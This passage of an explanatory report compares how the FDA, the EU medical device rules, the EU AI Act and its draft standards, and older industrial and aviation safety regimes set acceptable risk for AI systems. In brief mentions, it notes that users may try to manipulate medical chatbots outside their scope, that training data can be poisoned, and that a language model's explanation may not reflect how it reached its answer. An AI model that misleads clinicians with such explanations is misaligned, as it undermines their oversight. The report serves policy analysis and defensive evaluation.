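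The revision changes nothing for the X-ray tool, which fails the first condition because it analyses images. Chatbots for patients don't benefit either, because they don't advise health professionals. The revision matters most for software that reads a patient's record and tells the doctor which drug to prescribe. FDA does not review that software before sale, and the developer is the first to decide whether only one option is appropriate, much as providers in the EU decide whether their systems are exempt from the high-risk category. The remaining protection is the doctor's ability to check the software's reasoning. That protection may be weak when the software uses a large language model, because the model's explanation may not match how it reached its answer.

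### The 2026 discussion paper on generative AI

FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, on 18 August 2026. On its page for the paper, FDA states that it is neither draft nor final guidance, proposes no change of policy and does not address whether FDA has the legal authority for the approaches it discusses. The paper contains 26 questions, and the comment period ended on 19 October. Covington thinks formal policy could take months or years, judging by FDA's earlier work on AI, which went from a discussion paper in 2019 to an action plan in 2021 and major guidance years later.

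Sources disagree on whether FDA has already authorised any generative AI device. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that it had not. But *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), from Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares FDA submissions, cites UpDoc, which was cleared in December 2025 and uses a large language model under a clinician's supervision. The disagreement may be about definitions. FDA has described a generative device as one in which generative AI is integral to the output or functionality, and according to Innolitics, UpDoc's language model handles the conversation around a fixed protocol.

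#### Two axes of risk

The paper places each function of a device on a grid. One axis is what the function does, in four levels: giving information without directing anyone to act, directing someone to act, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting fully autonomously. The other axis is how bad the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output, from limited to severe. The amount of evidence required would rise along both axes.

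In the paper's examples, as Innolitics reports them, advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low on the grid and advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain ranks high, although both only provide information. Among systems that act by themselves, one that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Adding "talk to your doctor" does not make an instruction less directive, and a chat that begins with general information can drift into directing the patient. FDA would also treat needless alarm as harmful. If 20 of 1,000 people who ask a chatbot about chest pain are having a heart attack, a chatbot that sends all 1,000 to hospital misses none of the heart attacks but also sends 980 people who are not having one.

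In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) compares the axes to the probability and severity of harm in ISO 14971, the risk management standard for devices, because less oversight makes a wrong output more likely to hurt someone. The comparison is rough because a system's autonomy does not indicate how often it is wrong. An autonomous system that rarely errs may harm fewer people than a supervised one whose supervisor approves everything.

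The grid also does not show how its regions correspond to classes I to III or what evidence each region would require, as Covington points out. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), written for a business federation whose members include device makers, supports the two axes in principle but objects that manufacturers and reviewers have no consistent way to place a device on them. It also warns that sharp lines between categories would lead companies to design around those lines instead of reducing risk. This worry is fair, and any grid with distinct categories will have the problem to some degree.

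The paper suggests that functions for patients may rank as higher risk because patients cannot check the output. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects to treating a function as riskier just because its user is a patient. It contrasts a tool that gathers information for a later appointment with one that tells someone to change their medication now. The example is persuasive, but it doesn't refute FDA's point, because a patient would still be less likely than a doctor to notice a mistake in the same medication advice.

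#### Benchmarks first, then clinical confirmation

People can ask a generative device almost anything, so nobody can test every possible exchange. FDA suggests borrowing from how medicine evaluates doctors, who also qualify without having faced every case. Doctors sit exams, practise under supervision and undergo further checks later. The counterparts for a device would be benchmarks, clinical confirmation and monitoring in use.

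Benchmarks are large sets of tests that involve no patient care. The manufacturer would run them on the finished product, as configured for real use, because good results for the underlying model alone would not show how the product behaves. Innolitics lists ten elements, from which a manufacturer would choose according to the device's purpose and risk:

- Safety: recognising emergencies and escalating them correctly, staying within the intended scope even when users try to manipulate the device, and admitting uncertainty.
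- Clinical proficiency: medical knowledge, gathering information, calculations such as doses, and communication.
- Generalisability: giving consistent answers when the wording changes, and performing well across groups of patients, including people with different accents or levels of literacy.
- Agentic competence, for systems that carry out several steps or use other software: planning within safe limits, noticing when a tool has failed, and stopping for human approval before anything irreversible.

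The manufacturer would set the methods and pass marks in advance. The people who grade the answers should be independent of both the manufacturer and the model's developer, and so should any language model used as a grader. Questions from public benchmarks may have been in the model's training data, so a high score may reflect only memorized answers.

Because a device can pass such tests and still fail with real patients, FDA would add clinical confirmation. The five methods below increase in rigour and in how far they expose patients to the device:

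1. Testing on real inputs from past patients.
2. Shadow deployment, in which the device runs in a clinic but staff do not see its output.
3. Conversations with actors trained to play patients.
4. Review of the device's handling of real cases by clinicians.
5. A prospective study, sometimes a randomised trial.

Not every device would need a prospective study. Since many medical questions have no single correct answer, the paper suggests comparing a device with either the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or a median clinician in practice. The choice matters because the two standards can give different results. If the typical clinician agrees with the expert consensus in 80 percent of cases, a device that agrees in 82 percent beats the median clinician but still departs from the consensus in 18 percent. Digital Health Insights observes that human clinicians do not face a strict limit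 on their number of mistakes either. But a device repeats its mistakes wherever it is sold, so they can affect many more patients than one doctor's mistakes do.

The comparison with licensing has weaknesses. We can learn a lot about a doctor from an exam partly because human abilities tend to go together. Someone who can explain the treatment of heart failure can usually also tell that 500 kilograms is an implausible weight for a patient. Language models are less predictable, so a benchmark of a few skills is weaker evidence about the rest. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce rejects the word "competency" on related grounds. It wants FDA to test defined tasks, such as recognising when to escalate, without implying that a device has general, human-like competence. Most of the ten elements could be broken down into such tasks, so the two positions are closer than they sound. The comparison also raises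 a legal problem, because in the United States doctors are licensed by states and not by FDA. Some of the legal experts in Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* question the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job.

Lenz raises what may be the most basic objection, that the paper does not discuss how to write design requirements for a device whose outputs vary and which may change continuously. Pass marks should come from the manufacturer's design requirements. Without a way to write them, a company could run all ten kinds of benchmark and still have no principled way to decide whether 94 percent is enough. In Lenz's view, the paper should arguably have addressed this question before discussing risk and testing.

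#### Models made by someone else

Many generative devices will run on a foundation model, a general-purpose model that another company built and may change at any time. The device manufacturer would still have to prove that the finished product is safe and effective, but it may know little about the model inside. FDA therefore raises the idea of a voluntary master file, in which the model's developer would give FDA confidential information such as the model's architecture, the sources of its training data, its known failures in healthcare and how the developer announces updates. With the developer's permission, device manufacturers could then refer to the file in their own applications without reading it. Filing would not authorise the model for any medical use (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026).

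A lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive likened this to a capsule maker that tells FDA its ingredients but keeps them from the drug company that buys the capsules. Unlike a capsule's fairly stable recipe, a model behind a cloud service may change overnight. A master file would help with such changes only if the developer commits to giving notice of updates, and FDA acknowledges that developers have limited incentive to disclose anything.

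Healthcare provider groups urged the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of their AI tools, arguing that the makers are best placed to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*).

#### Can monitoring make up for weaker evidence?

The paper's most consequential question is whether the FDA should accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about benefits and risks in return for more monitoring after sale. This monitoring could include repeating the benchmarks, having independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watching for drift, a gradual change in performance.

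Innolitics argues strongly for the exchange. A study before launch tests one version on one group of patients, often months before anyone uses the product, and its cost can bankrupt a small company. Monitoring can catch problems that no such study could reveal. The consultancy sells this kind of work and has lobbied for the idea since 2024, but its argument that a study only shows how a device performs at one point in time is sound, particularly for devices whose underlying model keeps changing.

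The case for monitoring is less convincing for rare, serious errors. If a device gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 1,000 and clinicians review a random sample of 300, they have a 74 percent chance of seeing no dangerous advice. A larger sample would be more likely to include some, but only after patients had received it. Monitoring also depends on someone acting on the results. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University who welcomes FDA's interest in monitoring, told MedTech Dive that vendors should keep their products working well over time, but said "that's not always happening".

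Industry is also divided over more monitoring. In earlier comments to FDA, the device makers' association AdvaMed warned against duplicative or prescriptive monitoring requirements and preferred to rely on existing quality systems, according to MedTech Dive. Patients would be worse off if companies were allowed lighter studies in return for more monitoring and then successfully resisted the monitoring. Lenz thinks the monitoring ideas may need new legal powers. Lenz adds that FDA's guidance already allows data collected after sale to settle some remaining questions about effectiveness, but that FDA has been reluctant to use this option.

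FDA is already trying a bolder version on a small scale. Its TEMPO pilot lets selected companies collect real-world data on digital health products that lack premarket authorisation. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone through an AI voice agent. *GenAI*, a report from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS), puts the number of comments at more than 500. The pilot's results should be better evidence on this question than the arguments in those comments.

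### The European test

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021, also weighs benefits against risks, but it sets three separate requirements. The device must perform as its manufacturer intends. It must have a clinical benefit. Its risks must be acceptable when weighed against the benefits to the patient, and compatible with a high level of protection of health and safety.

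Performance here means the ability to achieve the stated purpose. If the X-ray tool is meant to move suspicious images to the front of the queue, it performs well if it does that. Clinical benefit also requires either a positive effect on a person's health, shown by measurable outcomes that are relevant to patients, including outcomes related to diagnosis, or a positive effect on patient management or public health. The thirteen hours saved in the English trial might qualify as better patient management, even though patients did not get a diagnosis detectably sooner. Under EU guidance, the manufacturer of medical software has to provide evidence that the output is linked to the medical condition, that the software processes its inputs accurately, and that the output is clinically useful for the intended patients.

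A medical AI tool meets the US definition of safety if its benefits outweigh its risks and no unreasonable risk remains. In the EU, the manufacturer must also reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the benefit-risk ratio. If a cap on waiting times would protect patients whose cancers the X-ray tool misses, without making other patients worse off, the manufacturer should build it in, even if the tool's benefits already far outweigh its risks. The EU regulation also refers to the generally acknowledged state of the art, so a miss rate that is acceptable today may not be once better tools are common.

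The regulation lets a manufacturer use clinical data from an equivalent device, which resembles the 510(k) route. But the two devices must match in their technical, biological and clinical characteristics, and the manufacturer needs sufficient access to the other device's data, which a competitor may refuse to share. Equivalence also only supplies evidence, so the manufacturer must still show that its own device has an acceptable benefit-risk ratio, whereas FDA clears a 510(k) submission by finding the two devices equivalent.

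The EU leaves more of the standard-setting to companies. The manufacturer specifies and justifies how much clinical evidence its device needs. For all but the lowest-risk devices, a notified body, which is an outside organisation that the manufacturer pays, checks the case. Two notified bodies could reasonably disagree about whether an X-ray tool that misses one cancer in ten has an acceptable benefit-risk ratio, since the EU regulation, like 21 CFR 860.7, sets no numerical threshold.

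## What does the EU AI Act require of a high-risk system?

Under the EU's AI Act, the providers of the X-ray tool and the loan model must meet the same requirements, listed in Articles 8 to 15, although the tool can delay a cancer diagnosis and the model can only deny someone a loan. These requirements don't limit how many cancers the tool may miss or how many reliable borrowers the model may turn away.

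Most of the requirements concern the provider's processes and documents. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) splits Articles 9 to 15 into 87 separate requirements, which four raters with backgrounds in AI sorted by type. They classified 27 as dealing directly with something that can go wrong in an AI system, such as unrepresentative data, 40 as requiring a process, and 20 as requiring documents. The raters all came from the same institution, and lawyers might have sorted some requirements differently, but processes and documents would remain the majority unless many were reclassified.

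### When the requirements take effect

Providers do not have to meet these requirements yet. Under the original Act, the requirements would have applied from 2 August 2026 to the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products. Technical standards and national authorities were both running late, so the European Parliament and Council postponed both dates through the Digital Omnibus, which was published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later. Under Article 113 of the Act, the requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, including the loan model, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, including the X-ray tool.

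A system already on the market on the relevant date is exempt from the requirements until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. According to the recitals, one unit sold lawfully before the relevant date also exempts later units of the same type and model. The loan model's provider could launch in November 2027 and sell unchanged copies to banks for years without meeting Articles 8 to 15. The exemption rewards providers for launching early and leaving the design unchanged, which is bad practice for a credit model because the link between income and repayment shifts with the economy.

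### The eight articles

The July amendments left most of the wording of these articles unchanged, as shown in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

Article 8 sets out the general duty to comply. The provider must consider the system's intended purpose and, as under EU device law, the generally acknowledged state of the art.

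Article 9 requires a risk management system that runs for the whole life of the AI system. Under the current wording on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, the provider must identify and estimate the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, add any that come to light after sale, and take measures against them. It must consider both intended use and foreseeable misuse, such as a bank using a mortgage score to set credit card limits. It must also consider whether the system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups.

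Article 10 requires the data sets for training, validation and testing to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. The provider must look for gaps, such as the loan model's missing repayment data on refused applicants, and for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and must take steps against those biases. To check whether the model treats ethnic groups differently, the provider may need data on ethnic origin, which EU data protection law restricts. A new Article 4a, which takes over a rule from Article 10, permits the provider to use such data if no other data would do, including synthetic or anonymised data, and if the provider deletes the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias. Article 10 does not specify how large a difference between groups is too large.

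Under Article 11, the provider must write technical documentation before the system goes on sale and keep it up to date. The documentation must give authorities enough information to judge whether the system complies. Smaller companies may use a simplified form, which the Commission must supply.

Article 12 requires the system to be able to log events automatically, so that investigators can later reconstruct a dangerous situation. The rules are most specific for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where the log must record when someone used the system, which database it searched, what input produced a match, and who verified the result. CEN-CENELEC's draft standard *prEN 18229-1* has a clause for each item.

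Article 13 requires instructions for the deployer that give the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, the circumstances in which it may become risky and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups. The hospital should learn from these instructions that the X-ray tool's provider has tested it only on adults.

Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for the police and border authorities where it would be disproportionate. The provider of the loan model can build in an override, but it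 doesn't control whether a loan officer with 200 files a day has time to use it.

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. Robustness means that the system copes with errors, faults and inconsistencies. If a system keeps learning after sale, the provider must also address feedback loops, in which biased outputs become later training data. The cybersecurity rules cover attacks specific to AI, such as data poisoning, where someone plants misleading examples in the training data. Since July, a system that meets certain conditions of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirement.

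### Two levels without numbers

Article 9(5) requires measures that leave the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, at a level that "is judged to be acceptable". It does not specify who makes this judgment. In practice the provider makes it first, and an authority may disagree later.

The same paragraph requires the provider to eliminate or reduce risks by design "in as far as technically feasible", then to control what remains, and then to inform and perhaps train deployers. This is roughly the order in the ISO/IEC guide. But technical feasibility, if taken literally, is a much stricter test than acceptability. It is technically feasible to eliminate wrongful loan refusals by building a model that never recommends a refusal, but no bank would buy such a model. The legislators probably did not intend the literal reading, since Article 9(4) refers to an "appropriate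 balance" in implementing the measures.

Article 9(3) limits Article 9 to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. Read literally, this excludes any risk that nobody can reasonably reduce, so the provider never has to judge whether such a risk is acceptable. That would be a strange way to treat the risks that are hardest to reduce. A court could avoid this result by holding that a clear warning to the deployer reduces almost any risk a little.

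The Act requires some numerical thresholds but lets the provider choose them. Article 9(8) requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. The provider of the X-ray tool might write down, before testing, that the tool must flag at least 90 percent of visible lung cancers. If the tool then flags 87 percent, it fails, and lowering the threshold to 85 percent afterward would defeat the purpose of defining it in advance. But if the provider had chosen 85 percent before testing, the same tool would have passed. An authority could still object that 85 percent does not suit the intended purpose, but it would need some basis for a higher figure.

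The requirement of "appropriate" accuracy in Article 15 works in much the same way. The provider must declare the level of accuracy and the relevant metrics in the instructions. If one X-ray tool has a declared sensitivity of 85 percent and another 95 percent, with similar specificity, both providers can call their figure appropriate, but hospitals will presumably prefer the second. Disclosure then partly serves the purpose of a threshold. It helps loan applicants much less, because they neither choose the model nor receive the instructions. The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, which would make declared figures easier to compare without setting a minimum.

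### One process for injuries and for rights

A wrongly refused loan is not a harm under the ISO/IEC guide's definition. Article 9 goes further than the guide by putting fundamental rights into the same process as health and safety. Fundamental rights are those in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, such as privacy, non-discrimination and a fair trial.

A good argument for a single process is that separate teams for safety, equality and privacy could each make a sensible decision that worsens another team's problem. Suppose the X-ray tool misses more cancers in one ethnic group than in others. This is both a safety problem and an equality problem, and to correct it the provider may need data on patients' ethnic origin, which intrudes on their privacy.

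However, the methods come from product safety and are not well suited to protecting rights. Safety engineers mostly look for things that go wrong, such as a part breaking or a user pressing the wrong button, but a system can violate rights while working as intended. A search for malfunctions would not find the problem with the loan model, which uses ethnic origin because doing so improves its predictions.

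"Acceptable" also means something different when the risk is to rights. A hospital can reasonably accept that the X-ray tool will miss some cancers if patients as a whole are better off. Discrimination law does not allow a bank to discriminate against even one applicant in 10,000. The provider might judge a risk of that size acceptable under Article 9(5), but the rejected applicant could still sue the bank. An acceptable risk to rights can therefore only mean a risk low enough for the system to go on the market, and any violation that occurs is still unlawful.

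The overall residual risk is even harder to assess, because the provider has to make one judgement about missed cancers, unequal treatment and intrusions into privacy, which have no common unit. It could set a separate limit for each and require the system to meet all of them. It would then not have to decide how bad a delayed diagnosis is compared with a breach of privacy, but it would still have to decide how strict each limit should be.

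Practice seems to be behind the law here. *Assessing high-risk artificial intelligence*, by the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), examines how to assess these risks. Slides on its findings (CSD, 2025) describe a fragmented approach to mitigation that does not fully cover the potential risks to rights. The assessment recommended in the slides ends with whether the system needs to interfere with a right at all (necessity) and whether the purpose justifies the interference (proportionality). European courts ask the same questions about restrictions on rights. Estimates of probability and severity help answer these questions but cannot settle them.

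### Where the standards stand

The Act's drafters expected harmonised standards to supply the missing detail. The European Commission requested standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. CEN and CENELEC are writing them in a joint committee. Once a standard is cited in the Official Journal, a provider who follows it is presumed to comply, leaving the authorities to prove otherwise.

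EN 18286, on quality management, came out in 2026, although CEN's catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence*, still lists it as a draft. It supports Article 17, which requires providers to have written procedures for matters such as design, testing and incident reporting. The Commission asked for a new standard because the goals and definitions of the existing international standard on AI management, ISO/IEC 42001, do not match the Act's. Like ISO 13485 for medical devices, EN 18286 governs the organisation and sets no level of performance for its products. On the scope and strength of fundamental rights, the 2025 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286*, refers readers to the Charter and to the unfinished standard on risk management.

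The standards on accuracy, robustness and bias matter most for anyone looking for numerical thresholds. CEN and CENELEC have been preparing one document on accuracy and robustness, as a companion to prEN 18229-1, and another on managing bias. Neither appears to have been published by early December 2026. The Commission also does not appear to have cited any standard for the Act's high-risk requirements in the Official Journal, so none gives a presumption of conformity yet.

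The risk management standard, prEN 18228, has at least reached public consultation. Its drafters sent a version to the Commission in December 2025, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). The version for comment, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), is dated May 2026. National standards bodies collect the comments. The German consultation closed only on 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), so the text may still change.

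The draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but it "does not specify acceptable risk levels". This approach is older than the draft, since ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), better known as ISO 14971, contains almost the same sentence.

### From hazard to overall residual risk

The following example uses invented figures to illustrate the steps in prEN 18228. Suppose the provider of the loan model is worried about the model rejecting applicants who would repay, and has trial data from a bank that lent to some applicants regardless of their score.

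1. Management adopts a policy on acceptable risk, and the provider turns it into criteria. One criterion is that the share of good borrowers whom the model rejects may differ between ethnic groups by at most 2 percentage points.
2. The provider describes the intended purpose and foreseeable misuse, then looks for hazards. The draft traces each hazard through a risk scenario and a hazardous situation to a harm. Here the hazard might be that the model treats certain postcodes as a sign of unreliability. In the scenario, a reliable borrower from one of those districts applies for a mortgage. The situation becomes hazardous when the bank relies on her low score, and the harm is a wrongful refusal.
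3. The provider estimates the probability and severity of the harm and compares the result with the criterion. The gap between groups is 6 points, which is too much.
4. It tries to control the risk, starting with the design. Without postcodes, the gap falls to 3 points. With a human review of every refusal near the cut-off, it falls to 1.5. The provider has to verify that both measures are in place and work.
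5. It evaluates the residual risk again. The gap is now below 2 points, so this risk passes, and the provider checks that it has dealt with every other hazard on its list.
6. It evaluates the overall residual risk, for which it needs a criterion of its own.
7. It reviews the whole process before release and keeps collecting information afterwards, which may send it back to an earlier step.

Step 6 matters because small risks add up. Suppose that the model has six independent hazards, each with a chance of 1 in 1,000 of seriously harming an applicant, and that the provider's limit for a single hazard is 1 in 500. Every hazard passes. The chance that at least one of them harms the applicant is

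$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^6 \approx 0.006$$

or 6 in 1,000. If the overall limit is 4 in 1,000, the model fails although each of its parts passed.

The result in step 5 depends on the 2-point limit, which the provider chose. A limit of 10 points would have been equally objective, since anybody could check whether the model met it. The original model would have passed under that limit, even though it used postcodes and had no human review. The draft has an annex on objective evidence for such criteria and defines objective evidence as data that support the existence or truth of something. Data can show how large the gap is in comparable models, but not how large a gap society should accept.

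The draft's instruction to take the state of the art into account partly constrains the limits providers can set. If most lenders' models have a gap of 2 points, a limit of 10 would be hard to defend. But the draft defines the state of the art as generally accepted good practice, so the standard would be lax in an industry where every model has a gap of 10 points. Providers of a new kind of system may also have nothing to compare it with.

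Annex C of the draft covers how protection varies between fundamental rights and how to set acceptability criteria for interferences. An interference is any restriction of a right, whether justified or not. The Charter's ban on torture allows no exceptions, so no level of interference with it could be acceptable. A law may restrict privacy, however, if the restriction is necessary and proportionate and leaves the essence of the right intact. A provider therefore cannot use one scale of tolerable interference for all rights. The annex is "informative", meaning that it offers guidance and imposes no requirements, so a provider could conform to the standard without following the annex's advice, even though fundamental rights are probably where it needs the most help.

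### Who should decide how much risk is acceptable?

The Commission's original proposal for the Act required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, called this unworkable, especially if interpreted narrowly. Providers can almost always reduce a risk further by spending more or by making the system do less, so the rule sets no point at which they can stop. Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred amendments from the European Parliament that introduced reasonableness and the weighing of costs and benefits, and made the role of values in these judgements more explicit.

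Reasonableness is familiar from the law of negligence. In a well-known American formula, someone should take a precaution if its burden $B$ is smaller than the probability $p$ of the harm multiplied by the loss $L$:

$$B < p \times L$$

Suppose that reviewing a refusal by hand costs €30 and uncovers a wrongful refusal in one case out of 50. If a wrongful refusal does €2,000 worth of harm, each review prevents €40 of harm on average, which is more than it costs. If the harm is €1,000, each review prevents only €20 of harm and isn't worth doing. Under "as far as possible", the provider would have to arrange reviews in both cases. The formula limits what the provider must do, but somebody still has to choose between €1,000 and €2,000, and the lender has an interest in the lower figure. Fraser and Bello y Villarino therefore also wanted regulators to issue detailed guidance or be involved, and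 the people affected to have a real say.

The final Act adopted only part of this. Article 9(3) uses "reasonably" to limit which risks count, but the word does not qualify the judgement of acceptability in Article 9(5). "As far as possible" became "as far as technically feasible", which has much the same problem. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* interprets the final text according to proportionality, with stricter controls for more severe risks, and it too calls for further guidance.

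Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt raised a different objection in *Three pathways for standardisation and ethical disclosure by default under the European Union Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). Whoever writes the standard has to make hard value choices to interpret words such as "fairness". If standards bodies make those choices, they lack democratic legitimacy, because their committees consist largely of technical experts and tend to exclude the wider public. If they instead write down only what people already agree on, the companies that build and use the systems have to make the hard choices, and the standard creates a false sense of safety. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt recommend standards that require minimum testing, documentation and public reporting, so that people with the legitimacy to decide have the information they need.

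The May draft of prEN 18228 seems to have taken the course they warned about. It lets the provider decide what level of risk is acceptable. Once the Commission cites the standard, a provider that follows it will have a presumption of conformity, though how far that presumption would reach is debatable. Since the standard specifies no level, an authority could argue that following it proves only that the provider set criteria and applied them, and that the criteria themselves can still be challenged. This seems the better reading, because otherwise a provider could make almost any risk legally acceptable by writing a generous enough criterion.

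Defenders of the standards reply that a general standard could not do much better. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, point out that a miss rate that is acceptable for content moderation would be unacceptable in a tool that supports diagnosis. They propose general standards that would define methods, processes and kinds of evidence for all AI systems, and separate profiles that would set the thresholds for each sector. A profile for clinical triage could require a minimum sensitivity and specificity at stated levels of prevalence, and confidence estimates that are equally reliable across demographic groups. A profile for rail transport could use the same families of tests with different limits. Where nobody knows the right threshold yet, a standard could require the provider to release the system in stages and watch for early signs of harm.

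This convincingly explains why prEN 18228 contains no numbers, since any single figure for all high-risk systems would be far too strict for some and dangerously lax for others. It is a weaker answer to Laux and colleagues, because somebody still has to write the profiles. A medical profile could draw on regulators' and clinicians' long experience of arguing about acceptable miss rates. But knowledge of banking does not settle how unequally the loan model may treat reliable borrowers from different groups. If the same committees wrote the banking profile, it would raise the same problem of legitimacy.

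The Act also requires the Commission to issue guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15. These could include worked examples of acceptable and unacceptable risk, but they would not bind the courts. Under Article 41, the Commission can also adopt common specifications, for example when the standards bodies deliver late or their standards do not sufficiently address concerns about fundamental rights. Common specifications give the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard, and a provider that departs from them must justify its own solution as at least equivalent. For a use like credit scoring, they look like the most legitimate route, because the Commission, unlike a standards committee, answers to the European Parliament. The Commission would also have to choose a figure and defend it in public. When the Parliament and Council postponed the requirements in July 2026, they listed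 common specifications among the items that were late.

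## How do vehicle, aircraft and industrial safety rules set a limit on failure?

Older safety rules for chemical plants and airliners set a maximum failure rate, but the AI Act sets none for high-risk systems. British workplace law requires employers to reduce risk until further reduction would cost far too much. Most new rules for self-driving vehicles compare the vehicle with a human driver.

### Safety integrity levels

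IEC 61508 is the general international standard for functional safety, meaning safety that depends on equipment, such as a system that shuts down a chemical plant when the pressure gets too high, working correctly. It assigns each safety function one of four safety integrity levels (SILs). If a plant needs a function at most about once a year, the level depends on the chance that the function fails when needed. Otherwise, the level depends on the rate of dangerous failures per hour.

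| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Chance of dangerous failure per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |

The level a function needs depends on how much it has to reduce the risk. Suppose that the pressure in a tank becomes dangerous once every 10 years, and that the company tolerates one explosion in 20,000 years. The highest acceptable chance that the shutdown system fails when needed is then

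$$\frac{1/20{,}000}{1/10} = 0.0005$$

or 1 in 2,000, which requires SIL 3. If the company tolerated an explosion every 2,000 years, SIL 2 would be enough. IEC 61508 supplies the method but not the tolerable frequency, so even this very precise system depends on a judgement that someone else has to make.

The failure rates apply to random hardware failures, such as a valve that sticks. Software fails because of design mistakes rather than wear, and it fails again whenever the same conditions recur. For these mistakes, IEC 61508 prescribes development and testing techniques that become stricter with each level, rather than a calculated probability.

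### One in a billion per flight hour

In a large airliner, a failure that would probably destroy the aircraft may have a probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. The figure comes from a rough calculation. Regulators started with a historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours and attributed a tenth of those accidents to the aircraft's systems. They then assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible system failures that could be catastrophic:

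$$10^{-6} \times \frac{1}{10} \times \frac{1}{100} = 10^{-9}$$

The target therefore began as a comparison with earlier aircraft, and the 100 was a convenient assumption.

Engineers divide such a target among the parts of a system. An automatic landing system might have two independent computers, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in any hour. The chance of both failing in the same hour is then 1 in 10 billion, which is within the limit. But if both computers run the same faulty program, they fail together, and multiplying their individual probabilities understates the risk. Nobody can measure the probability of such a failure directly, because a test long enough to show one failure in a billion hours would take more than 100,000 years.

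The aviation software standard, DO-178C, therefore assigns software a level of development rigour instead of a failure probability. The level depends on the worst effect that a fault could have:

| Worst effect | Limit for the system failure, per flight hour | Software level | Objectives the developer must meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
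| Major | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 |
| None | No limit | E | 0 |

Many of the objectives concern traceability. The developer must link each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and link the code back to a requirement. Code that matches no requirement is a warning sign, because nobody has considered what it might do. At level A, tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

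*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) reports that no commercial aircraft has crashed because of a failure in software developed under this standard. That record is narrower than it sounds, because tracing code to its requirements doesn't catch mistakes in the requirements themselves. In two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, software pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor, largely as its designers had specified. Boeing had not rated such a malfunction as catastrophic.

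### As far as reasonably practicable

British law requires employers to reduce risks at work "so far as is reasonably practicable". Since a 1949 court case about a coal mine, this has meant that an employer must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Engineers call this standard ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable".

The British duty is stricter than the American negligence formula, which requires a precaution only if it costs less than the harm it prevents on average. Suppose a sensor would cut a factory robot's lifetime chance of killing a worker from 3 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, the sensor is worth £4,000. If it cost £6,000, the negligence formula would not require it, but the British duty probably would, because a cost of one and a half times the benefit is unlikely to count as grossly disproportionate.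 At £100,000 the employer could probably do without it, though the law sets no exact ratio of cost to benefit.

In its guidance, the UK's Health and Safety Executive normally treats a yearly risk of death above about 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public, as intolerable whatever the cost of reducing it. It regards a risk below about 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those levels, the employer must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing so becomes grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

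This gives employers a stopping point, unlike the AI Act's "as far as technically feasible" standard. It also gets stricter as precautions become cheaper. Its weakness is that the employer usually does the calculation first and may overestimate the costs.

### Why learned models don't fit

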